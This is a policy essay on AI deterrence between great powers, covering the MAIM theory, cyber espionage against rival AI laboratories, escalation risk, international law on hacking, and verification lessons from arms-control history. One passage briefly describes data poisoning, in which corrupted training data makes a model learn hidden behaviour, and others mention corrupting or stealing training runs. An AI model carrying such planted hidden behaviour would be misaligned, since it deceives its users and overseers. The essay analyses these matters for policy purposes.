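A state that finds a foreign intruder in its computers has to work out what the intruder wanted. If it decides that the intruder only wanted information, it will probably cut off the access, tighten its security and perhaps complain in private. If it thinks the intruder was preparing to sabotage its AI programme or cut power to a city, it may retaliate or try to strike first. The computers often contain little evidence either way, and one influential theory of AI deterrence gives the state a reason to assume that the intruder was preparing an attack.

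### Spying as the first step towards sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. The theory is partly a prediction that great powers will sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects and partly advice on making that situation stable.

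The reasoning starts with superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. If only one state had it, that state could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI. Because both outcomes threaten them, they would rather sabotage the project than wait to see which occurs. Each state knows that the others reason this way, so none dares to openly bid for dominance.

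In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say they most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement.

States would respond in stages, starting with espionage to find the projects worth threatening, then moving to covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will later push states to accept inspections, which would make them less dependent on spying.

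This theory creates a problem for a state that only wants to monitor, because it puts hacking for information at the bottom of an escalation ladder with missile strikes near the top. A government that believes its rivals think this way has good reason to treat spying on its AI laboratory as the beginning of an attack.

### The dispute over MAIM

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique, whose main points Mazarr restates in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for when to strike. The two sides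 would watch each other with something close to paranoia, in what the three called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

They also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it abandons it or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence.

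| Condition | Difficulty for MAIM |
|---|---|
| A rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line | Fully automated research may come too close to superintelligence to leave time for a response |
| Others can see when it crosses the line | Even developers can't predict what their next model will do |
| The line is clear | Progress comes in small steps, and none of them obviously justifies an attack |
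| The threatened attack would work | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| The threatening state is willing to attack | Open strikes carry large diplomatic and military costs |
| The harm outweighs the gain | The gain might be world dominance |
| The rival weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could make leaders accept unusual risks |

Abecassis also found the proposal circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need to see the rival's progress before they can make a precise threat, and seeing it may require inspections. To avoid this problem, they might have to threaten something unrelated to AI, which would be far more dangerous. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed AI development on both sides but never stopped it.

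Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of the dangers critics describe come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, long enough to notice and disrupt it. They argue that red lines can be vague, since American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no state seems willing to test the threshold. They also argue that MAIM doesn't require identifying the saboteur, since a developer who expects sabotage is deterred whoever carries it out.

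The reply on red lines is reasonable, but the one on identification is weaker. An anonymous attack might delay a project as well as an open one, but the victim will still guess who did it and may guess wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja also don't show that better intelligence would be available. They write that intelligence agencies will spy on rival AI projects anyway. That is surely true, but it is little evidence of how well the agencies will understand what they find.

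Later work has mostly focused on how to avoid this situation. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the United States and China play a game in which both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Powerful new weapons and the chance to strike first made cooperation even harder. Repeating the game did too, although repetition often makes cooperation easier in games of this type. Cooperation became possible under some conditions once the model included dangers that both sides share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

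Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* puts rough probabilities on the theory. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, it gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The combined probability is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but they imply that a government shouldn't dismiss the possibility that its rival reasons this way.

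Mazarr would rather have both powers promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own projects hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to be able to survive an attack on its AI industry instead of threatening others. Mazarr still wants the best possible intelligence on Chinese AI. Supporters and critics of MAIM therefore both want to monitor rival AI projects, and they disagree mainly about what to do with the intelligence.

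### Why watching looks like preparing to attack

Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state arms to defend itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. Ben Buchanan applied the idea to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016).

Buchanan argues that a serious cyberattack takes a long time to prepare, so a state that might want one in a future crisis has to break in well beforehand. States also break in for defensive reasons, as the NSA did when it entered the networks of Chinese hackers to learn what they were planning against American targets. A state that discovers an intruder usually can't tell whether the purpose is attack or defense, because both begin with the same access. A cautious government will assume that the intruder is preparing an attack.

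In older versions of the security dilemma, states could reassure each other by choosing plainly defensive measures, such as fortifications. Hacking offers few equivalents, because access that lets a state read files often lets it damage them too.

An undiscovered intrusion can also be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then expect to win.

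### Volt Typhoon

The United States has recently been a target of offensive cyber access. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that hackers it called Volt Typhoon, and linked to the Chinese state, were in critical infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. In February 2024 American agencies including the NSA and the FBI said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years.

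The American agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for sabotage during a future crisis. Their targets did not fit ordinary espionage, because a water company has few secrets worth stealing. The hackers had also looked for routes from office computers to the equipment that runs pumps and power lines. But they had not caused a blackout or cut off anyone's water, so the agencies' conclusion is an inference about what the hackers meant to do later.

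China denied involvement. Its foreign ministry called the first accusation disinformation, and in 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre argued that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group and that American agencies had invented the link to China. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission and a warning over Taiwan.

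The pattern of targets makes the American reading more persuasive than the denial. Even so, the case shows how a government reasons when it finds an intruder who has done no damage. The United States considered where the intruder was and what the access would allow, and did not assume the intruder's intentions were harmless.

### Looking for data centres in a power company

Suppose an American agency hacks into a Chinese power company to look for hidden data centres. It wants hourly readings for large customers and a map of the grid that shows where an undisclosed steady load might be, but it doesn't want to switch anything off.

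In 2025, the security company Dragos reported that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had been inside the network of the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a small public utility in Massachusetts, for more than 300 days. The hackers had collected information on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. That layout would be useful both for planning a blackout and for finding a hidden data centre.

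The Chinese company's security staff would find much the same evidence, and they might remember a *New York Times* report in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid. A simple use of Bayes' rule shows how little the evidence might tell them. Suppose they start with a 30% belief that an American intrusion into a utility is preparation for an attack, which is odds of 3 to 7. They then find that the intruder has copied grid maps. They think 90% of attackers would do this, and 60% of spies looking for data centres. The odds become

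(3/7) × (0.90/0.60) ≈ 0.64, which is a probability of 39%.

If the intruder had touched only the billing system, the monitored state might think this three times as likely for a spy as for an attacker. The odds of an attack would then fall from 3/7 to 1/7, or a probability of 12.5%.

The agency can make its intrusion look less threatening by staying out of systems that control the grid. Billing records would often be enough to find an unusual load with its own meter. But this restraint only partly reassures the monitored state, because an attacker may also start in the billing system and move to the control systems later. Even a one-in-eight chance that a rival is preparing a blackout would alarm most governments.

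Breaking into a chip supplier's sales records would be less provocative, because that access could not be used to cut off a city's power. An agency choosing between targets should consider how provocative each would be as well as the quality of its data.

### When watching becomes stealing

The monitored state also has to worry about theft. Arnold points out in AI Frontiers that spying on a rival's progress towards superintelligence is hard to separate from stealing the secrets needed to get there first. Separating the two gets harder the more an agency needs to know.

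| What the agency can read | What it learns | What else the access might allow |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' invoices | That a site exists, and its rough size | Interfering with deliveries |
| Power company records | Where the site is, and how hard it is working | A power cut, if the access extends to control systems |
| Plans and test results | What the model is for, and what its developers think it can do | Copying research |
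| Training code | How efficient the methods are | Copying the methods, or corrupting the run |
| The model itself | What it can do, by testing it | Copying or deleting it |

The best way to judge a model is to run it, and an agency that wants to run it on its own computers has to copy it first. Photographing a missile silo by satellite, by contrast, doesn't give the agency a missile. The copy also takes up little space. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a single portable drive.

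A promise only to watch is therefore hard to believe in the cases at the bottom of this table. The monitored state can't check what the agency took, and the agency's own government may not be able to resist using it. Under a treaty that bans powerful models, a monitoring state that copied one would itself hold a banned model. A second government could then misuse the model or lose control of it.

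Theft could sometimes make sabotage less likely. Delaney notes that a state that can keep stealing its rival's best models may never fall far behind, and would then have no reason to attack. Mueller similarly suggests in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might be content to let the United States lead and copy the results, in which case sabotaging American laboratories would cut off its own source. Delaney doubts that a stolen model would be enough for China, which has fewer chips to run it on. The same reasoning makes American theft more frightening to China, because the United States could run a stolen Chinese model on a much larger scale.

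*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. If other states adopted the same policy, an American agency that copied a foreign model would trigger those responses, even if it did so only to assess the model.

An agency could limit the problem by collecting only test results and not accessing the model itself. It would learn less and depend on tests that the other side designed. It might also instruct its staff never to copy parameters, though the monitored state would have to trust the agency on this.

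### Quiet responses

Mueller sorts a state's options for preventing attacks on its AI projects into three groups: protecting the projects, threatening to punish attackers, and reassuring rivals so that they have less reason to attack. A state that has just discovered an intruder would probably start with protection, because that doesn't require anyone's agreement or certainty about who broke in. It might move the project to an isolated network, spread it across more sites, or build a spare.

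All of these steps would make the next attempt at monitoring harder, and they could also look like signs of guilt. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if a state hardens its AI projects and refuses to negotiate, its rivals can take this as confirming its hostile intentions. But an innocent state would also harden its networks after finding that a foreign state had broken into them. The monitoring state could then mistake a reaction to its own hacking for evidence of cheating.

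A state may be less likely to protest in public if it has something to hide. A government that finds an intruder at a secret training site can't easily complain, because it would have to explain what the site is. It has more to gain from saying nothing and feeding the intruder false documents. If the intruder is in a power company or an ordinary laboratory, the government can complain loudly, and other countries may sympathise. An open diplomatic crisis is therefore most likely when the agency's suspicion of covert training was wrong, or when the agency entered civilian infrastructure to check that suspicion.

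Threats of punishment don't deter secret intrusions well, because an intruder who expects to stay hidden has little to fear. Mueller considers the ability to identify attackers desirable in almost every case. It would help here too, because a state that knows which rival is in its network is less likely to retaliate against the wrong one.

### How often has hacking escalated?

Past cyber operations give some reason to expect a restrained response. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, 2014) found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states used cyber operations against each other between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the 110 recorded incidents were minor. *Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Maness, 2018) extended the data to 192 operations between 2000 and 2014. States often responded in kind or not at all, and no operation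 in the data is known to have started a war.

But zero wars in 192 operations doesn't prove that the risk is zero. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit at about 3/192, or 1.6% per operation, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 20 operations would carry a 27% chance of at least one war. The real risk is surely much lower for routine espionage, but the data alone can't show how much lower.

The data also include only operations that someone discovered and made public. Quiet spying that caused no trouble is missing, so the true number of harmless operations is much larger. But governments may have avoided the operations most likely to cause a war, so those are missing too.

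Experiments support this. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans to respond to hypothetical attacks on the United States, separately varying the means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the damage. People were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a conventional attack with the same effects, which suggests that they see hacking as a distinct kind of attack. However, the study tested the American public, while a few officials, perhaps in Beijing, would decide how to respond in a crisis over covert training.

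Wargames can give evidence from players who resemble the officials who would decide how a state responds. Schneider reviewed six annual games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, whose players included military officers and government experts. In five of the six, players held back their offensive cyber operations until conventional fighting had begun because they worried that earlier use would escalate the crisis. Yet they seldom responded with force when the other side launched cyberattacks against them.

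A later study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), is more worrying. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis game with 580 players, varying whether a team had a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system and whether its own was vulnerable. Teams that had a way to hack the other side were inclined to use it. Teams that knew of a weakness in their own system leaned towards delegating or automating decisions about nuclear weapons, which could make an accidental launch more likely. The players were restrained about much else, but they behaved differently when their survival depended on the target.

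### A programme that seems decisive

A government might come to see its AI programme in the same way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a fear that one state could use advanced AI to gain a lasting advantage over all others and threaten their survival. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible, but a government that believes it is might risk even nuclear war to prevent it.

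A simple threshold shows why the stakes matter so much. Let *p* be the monitored state's belief that an intruder is preparing to sabotage it, *L* what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded, and *C* the cost of striking first, including any retaliation. If a first strike would prevent the whole loss, it looks worthwhile when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

If the loss is only twice the cost of striking, the state has to be at least 50% sure, so neither the 39% nor the 12.5% from the power company example would be enough. If leaders think the loss would be ten times the cost, 10% is enough, and both figures exceed it. The threshold differs because the programme is worth more in the second case, even though the intrusion and the evidence are the same.

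*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar comparison with nuclear weapons. If a first strike has a 10% chance of destroying the other side's arsenal, the prize would have to be worth more than nine times the damage from a failed strike to justify the attack, even leaving aside the cost of the attack itself. A state that waits is reasonably safe because the other side faces the same calculation. In the paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not offer this safety, because the side that comes second is either dominated by the winner or shares in the disaster if the winner loses control of its AI.

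This depends on a strong assumption about what AI can do. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that a state with a well-protected nuclear arsenal could still deter an invasion by a rival with far better AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that neither side gains complete control at a single moment. Both arguments give leaders good reasons to wait. But Mueller notes that leaders' beliefs matter more than whether they are right, and a technology company seeking investment has little reason to understate what its product can do.

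So far, neither government seems to believe it is about to lose the AI competition. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Past restraint is therefore a fair guide to how China would react to an intrusion today, but it would be a poor one after a breakthrough that persuaded either government it was about to lose.

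Promises might help, but Patell and Guest give two reasons a rival would discount them. A state that gains overwhelming power may no longer care about the penalties for breaking them, and by then its leaders may have changed or want different things. Both problems apply to a promise to use cyber access only for monitoring. Even if the current government meant the promise, the next one would inherit the access.

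### Can spying calm a rival?

Good intelligence can also prevent a crisis by showing that a fear is unfounded. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. As late as June 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. By September, photographs from the new Corona satellites had helped cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably lower. President Lyndon Johnson later said that before it had this knowledge, the country had been building things it didn't need and harbouring needless fears.

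Sarah Kreps's chapter in the collection on AGI gives a reason to expect something similar with AI. She thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have, because uncertainty leads them to miscalculate. An agency that read a suspected project's files and found an ordinary cloud service might stop its government from sabotaging the project.

The comparison has limits because a hacker inside an AI laboratory is more threatening than a Corona satellite or a U-2 spy plane. The hacker's access might also allow sabotage or theft. Corona could photograph a missile base but not damage it, so the Soviet Union had no reason to mistake the satellite for the start of an attack. The earlier U-2 planes were more provocative than Corona. Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later.

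Soviet missile launchers were large objects in the open that satellites could photograph, while an agency that finds no sign of covert training may have looked in the wrong network. Even after learning that it was ahead, the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced the American lead in a speech. Some historians think that this public exposure of Soviet weakness encouraged Nikita Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year. Washington could reveal what it knew without losing its satellites, but a government that tells a rival what it has read in the rival's files will probably lose its access. It may therefore have to keep even reassuring findings from the allies and treaty partners who most need to hear them.

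## Is such monitoring lawful, and could it support a treaty?

No treaty forbids governments from spying on each other in peacetime, and states disagree about whether copying files from a foreign computer breaks international law. Sabotaging a training run is much harder to defend. Governments are unlikely to accept hacking as openly as they once accepted spy satellites, but a treaty body could still use what hackers find to decide where to send inspectors.

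### Does copying files violate sovereignty?

The usual starting point is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote for a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It has no legal force, though more than fifty states reviewed the text before publication, and all the experts had to agree on every rule. Under its rule on peacetime spying, cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but the method used might.

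*The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Jensen, 2018) reports that most of the experts thought copying data remotely broke no rule, while a few thought a severe enough theft could. Most thought that an agent who enters a country and plugs a USB drive into a government computer violates that country's sovereignty, its exclusive authority over its own territory. By that reasoning, if Makovsky's account of the Al Kibar photographs is right, Israel violated the sovereignty of Austria, where the computer was, but not that of Syria, whose secrets were on it.

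The African Union, which has 55 member states, took a stricter view in February 2024. It holds that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computers on another state's territory without permission, even if it does no damage. Terry (2024), in *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law*, defends this view by comparing hacking to flying over a country. An aircraft violates foreign airspace by crossing it without permission, and American officials called the Chinese surveillance balloon of 2023 a violation of sovereignty without claiming it had done any damage.

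Britain is at the other extreme. In a 2018 speech that Just Security quotes, Jeremy Wright, then attorney general, said international law contained no specific rule against violating sovereignty by hacking. The UK Government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) kept to this position. On the British view, hacking is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on intervention. France, Germany and Canada have rejected the British view. Germany and Canada also reject the African Union's view, because they think an intrusion violates sovereignty only if it causes some harm.

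Terry argues that the Tallinn experts' view can't be customary law because too many states now oppose it. Customary law rests on what states do and what they believe the law requires. Terry's count of opposing states is doubtful in part, since it includes China and Russia because they objected to a treaty clause that lets police reach some data across borders, yet both are known for enormous hacking operations.

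Kurosaki (2026) replies in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Lawfare) that a state doesn't weaken a rule by breaking it, so long as it denies the act rather than claiming a right to it. But spies deny almost everything, so a denial is weak evidence that their government thinks spying is illegal. Victims haven't always called it illegal either. After hackers took the records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015, a former director of the CIA and NSA called the hack "honorable espionage work".

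### When disruption breaks the law

The rule of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another over matters the other is free to decide. Chatham House (2019) describes coercion as depriving a state of its free will to compel an outcome. Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, said in her 2022 speech *International Law in Future Frontiers* that coercion separates unlawful intervention from "routine and legitimate information-gathering". Reading a laboratory's test results is not coercive because it compels nothing, but stopping its training run overrides a government's decision, and Braverman's definition is broad enough to cover that. Her definition also covers cutting off power to homes and hospitals, so a state could not lawfully black out a district to stop one data centre.

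A treaty might change this. Jensen reports that the experts expected states to have fewer matters they may decide alone as they accept international rules on those matters. A government that had signed a ban on large training runs would have given up its freedom to decide alone whether to allow them, so sabotaging a banned run might no longer count as intervention. The sabotage could still violate sovereignty or amount to a use of force.

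The British statement says a cyber operation can be a use of force if its effects resemble those of a conventional attack. Ruining thousands of chips would probably qualify. The first Tallinn Manual describes Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed centrifuges. Deleting a project's checkpoints is harder to classify because it damages nothing physical.

| Operation | African Union | Most Tallinn experts | Britain |
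|---|---|---|---|
| Copying files from a distance | Unlawful | No breach in itself | No breach in itself |
| Sending an agent to copy them on site | Unlawful | Violates sovereignty | No separate sovereignty rule |
| Stopping a run without physical damage | Unlawful | Depends on whether this counts as loss of function | Unlawful if coercive |
| Ruining the chips | Unlawful, probably force | Unlawful, probably force | Unlawful, probably force |

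A state that catches another breaking a treaty could try to justify sabotage as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal act meant to make the offender comply. The UK Government says countermeasures must be necessary and proportionate and may not involve force. It also says a state does not always have to give warning, since that could ruin a covert operation.

Countermeasures would face two limits. Jensen notes that they must not breach a duty owed to a third state, which is a problem if the data centre is in a third country. Under the UN International Law Commission's commentary on state responsibility, a state that takes countermeasures does so at its own risk. If the site turns out to have been doing something permitted, such as weather forecasting, the sabotage was illegal. In the earlier example, a single positive finding was right 46% of the time, so a government that acted on such findings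 would break the law more often than it enforced the treaty.

### Governments want protection for their own AI

Kurosaki argues that AI is making the permissive positions awkward for the governments that hold them. Britain and the United States have avoided a strict sovereignty rule because it would make their own agencies' hacking unlawful. They now also describe their AI infrastructure as a strategic asset that foreign states must not touch. For example, the Biden administration cited national security when it put export controls on the parameters of advanced models, though the Trump administration rescinded them in May 2025.

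A state that steals a model causes no physical damage or loss of function and doesn't force the victim's government to do anything, so the theft falls below both the Tallinn experts' threshold and Britain's. Kurosaki says the same is largely true of data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that the model learns hidden behaviour. The damage might not show for months or years. Researchers found that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the datasets behind major models for as little as $60.

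The victim could still impose sanctions or indict the hackers, as the United States has done for a decade. It could not take countermeasures, because these are allowed only in response to an unlawful act. Kurosaki says Washington can't put off the choice much longer, but doesn't tell it to adopt the strict rule.

A strict rule would protect American models but also make American monitoring of Chinese training runs unlawful. One possible middle course is the view of the legal scholar Chircop, cited by Kurosaki, that an intrusion violates sovereignty only if the harm is more than trivial. Under that test, copying a model's parameters would probably be unlawful, while reading an invoice or a power log might not be. This would suit a government that wanted to monitor without stealing, though the monitored state would still have to work out whether the intruder had stolen anything.

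Kurosaki also expects customary law to move towards the strict view, but the evidence is thin. It includes data protection laws that Kurosaki concedes are not themselves statements about international law. Kurosaki also relies on Terry's analysis, so the two are not independent. interface's *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity* describes the March 2026 launch of a permanent UN forum where states can now argue the matter. In July, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) announced that China had asked the forum to respect "digital sovereignty" as well as cyber sovereignty.

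### How spy satellites became acceptable

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, so each side checked the other with its own satellites. Neither side would discuss the satellites in public, and the treaty called them "national technical means". In 1978, President Carter confirmed for the first time that the United States had photographic satellites.

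Article XII of the treaty required each side to use its national technical means in line with generally recognised principles of international law. It barred each side from interfering with the other's means and from deliberately concealing things in ways that impeded verification, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. Another article set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two governments could raise suspicions privately.

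The arrangement caught a violation. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inside the Soviet Union. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation the next year. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking spacecraft, but they let Americans visit the site in 1987 and admitted the violation in 1989. Throughout those years the United States could discuss what it had seen and keep photographing the site.

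### Would hacking get the same treatment?

Jensen quotes a 1999 Pentagon study that explains why the law treats satellites and aircraft differently. The first satellites looked like harmless science, and no country could have stopped them, so states quickly accepted that anyone could fly one overhead. States had already used aircraft to spy on armies and bomb cities in the First World War, so they closed their airspace. Hacking is more like aircraft, because states know it can do damage and can often keep it out.

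The promise not to interfere with monitoring would be the hardest part to copy. If a treaty protected hacking as Article XII protected satellites, a laboratory might violate it by installing a software update that happened to shut out a foreign agency. Encrypting files or taking a cluster offline could count as deliberate concealment. No government would agree to leave its AI laboratories open in this way, because criminals and other states could exploit the same vulnerabilities.

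Cyber access also differs from satellite surveillance in that it depends on secrecy. The Soviet Union knew that satellites passed overhead and could do little about it, but a state that learns which computer an intruder is using can disconnect it the same day.

Negotiators could probably offer no more than toleration. Each side would expect the other to spy and would try to stop it, but would not treat a discovered intrusion as grounds for leaving the treaty. Even this would need careful wording. The MIRI draft counts cyber capabilities among national technical means and keeps the ABM Treaty's condition that such means be used consistently with principles of international law. A British lawyer could read that condition as permitting hacking, while an African Union lawyer could read it as a ban.

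Negotiations have sometimes survived the discovery of spying. In June 2015 Kaspersky reported that a spying program called Duqu 2.0 had infected its own network and had been found at venues for the talks between Iran and six world powers on Iran's nuclear programme. Kaspersky did not say who was responsible. Israel was suspected but denied involvement. The negotiators reached a deal a month later. But Israel was not a party to the talks, and they might have gone worse if Iran had caught one of the participating governments spying.

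Cold War negotiators also found a way to let each side read the other's data without breaking in. American stations picked up the measurements that Soviet missiles radioed to the ground during tests. The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed both sides to encrypt these signals unless doing so would impede verification. An AI treaty could similarly require declared data centres to publish readable power measurements or signed logs of what their chips were doing.

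Most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on this kind of cooperation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists audits, software records, hardware devices and whistleblower protection, but not espionage. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues give intelligence a supporting role. They think it can reveal undeclared sites and false declarations, but doubt that hacking could give a state reliable, continuing access to all of a rival's computations.

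### How American spying damaged the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure Iraq complied. UNSCOM had no spies of its own, so it depended on governments for tips, staff and equipment. The United States flew U-2 planes for it, and Israel passed it intelligence.

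Iraqi officials hid documents and equipment and moved them before inspectors arrived. From 1996, UNSCOM listened to their radio traffic with scanners that inspectors carried into the country, and American, British and Israeli agencies helped decode the recordings. This was spying, but UNSCOM ran it for its own inspections. In 1998 the United States took control of the operation and shared less of what it heard.

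In March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported a second operation, which was unrelated to UNSCOM's task. American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. For about three years they had used the antennas to intercept Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM.

The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing. The journalist William Arkin argued that the target list, which included many of the organisations that protected Saddam Hussein, drew on the eavesdropping. After years of accusing UNSCOM of spying, Iraq now had a good case.

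Iraq had already stopped cooperating in 1998, so the spying was only one reason the inspections ended. But it made UNSCOM much harder to defend, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it. The new body employed its staff directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give intelligence to inspectors but get none back. Iraq did not let inspectors return until November 2002, so when American agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its weapons programmes, there had been no inspectors in the country for almost four years.

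An AI treaty would run the same risk if it put inspectors or sensors inside data centres. If an agency secretly altered a power meter or network device to steal files, it would confirm suspicions about inspection. The agency would do less harm to the treaty by hacking from outside, without using the inspectors or their equipment.

### How nuclear inspectors use intelligence

The IAEA does not spy either, but it accepts intelligence from its member states. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. They give this as another reason to leave espionage to states, which have also spent decades building their intelligence services.

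North Korea shows how the process can work. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium, a bomb fuel, only once. The agency's laboratory tests suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite images then showed two sites that appeared to hold hidden waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect the sites and showed the images to its governing board. North Korea refused, and in April the board found it in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council.

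The inspectors learned where to look from American images, but other governments did not have to trust the CIA, because the IAEA had its own laboratory results and North Korea's refusal to admit the inspectors was public. The accusation still did not solve the problem, as North Korea kept the inspectors out of the two sites and tested a bomb in 2006.

Documents have been harder to use than images. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA papers that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. Within weeks the agency announced they were forgeries. One letter bore the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. The inspectors could detect the forgeries because they had the papers themselves and could check them against other records.

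The IAEA had less freedom with Iran. From 2005, the United States gave the agency files, said to come from an Iranian laptop, about work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them fakes. The agency could not give Iran copies of many of the files because the governments that supplied them wanted to protect their sources. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that this made it hard to demand answers. The IAEA compared the information with material from more than ten states and with its own findings, and in 2011, six years after the United States began sharing the files, it judged the information credible overall.

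### From a secret finding to a public accusation

Suppose an American agency has hacked into a Chinese shipping company's network and finds an invoice for servers with 1,000 H100-equivalents, delivered to a warehouse that China has not declared under a treaty. The agency can't publish the invoice without the company discovering the intrusion. The UK Government says states have no general legal duty to disclose the evidence behind a public accusation over hacking. But after the false American claims about Iraq's weapons, few governments would accept an unsupported American accusation.

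The agency could use the invoice to look for evidence it can show. The invoice gives an address, so the agency can order satellite images of the warehouse and look for new cooling units. Customs officials in the country that exported the servers may also hold a matching record. If either search succeeds, the United States can present that evidence without mentioning the hack.

The suspecting state can then raise the matter in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, ideally through a standing commission like the one under the ABM Treaty. If the answer is unsatisfactory, verifiers can concentrate on the suspicious site, then ask for more intrusive checks, and in extreme cases demand that the suspected state turn off some or all of its AI clusters while they investigate. Each step gives an innocent state a chance to clear itself, but also gives a guilty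 one time to finish training, since a 1,000-chip cluster needs only 12 days to reach the MIRI draft's ceiling.

An inspection is the best way to turn a tip into shared evidence, but it has to happen quickly. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can still find months later, as they did at Al Kibar. At eight chips per server, 1,000 chips fit into 125 servers, which a determined crew could load onto trucks within the 24 hours the MIRI draft allows. The power cables and cooling equipment would remain and would look suspicious, but would not show what the servers had been doing.

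The inspection could also expose the source. Suppose Chinese officials put the chance that a rival has discovered the warehouse at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and assume that inspectors would certainly come if it had. If inspectors otherwise visit 2% of such buildings at random each month, a visit raises the odds to

(1/9) × (1/0.02) ≈ 5.6, which is a probability of 85%.

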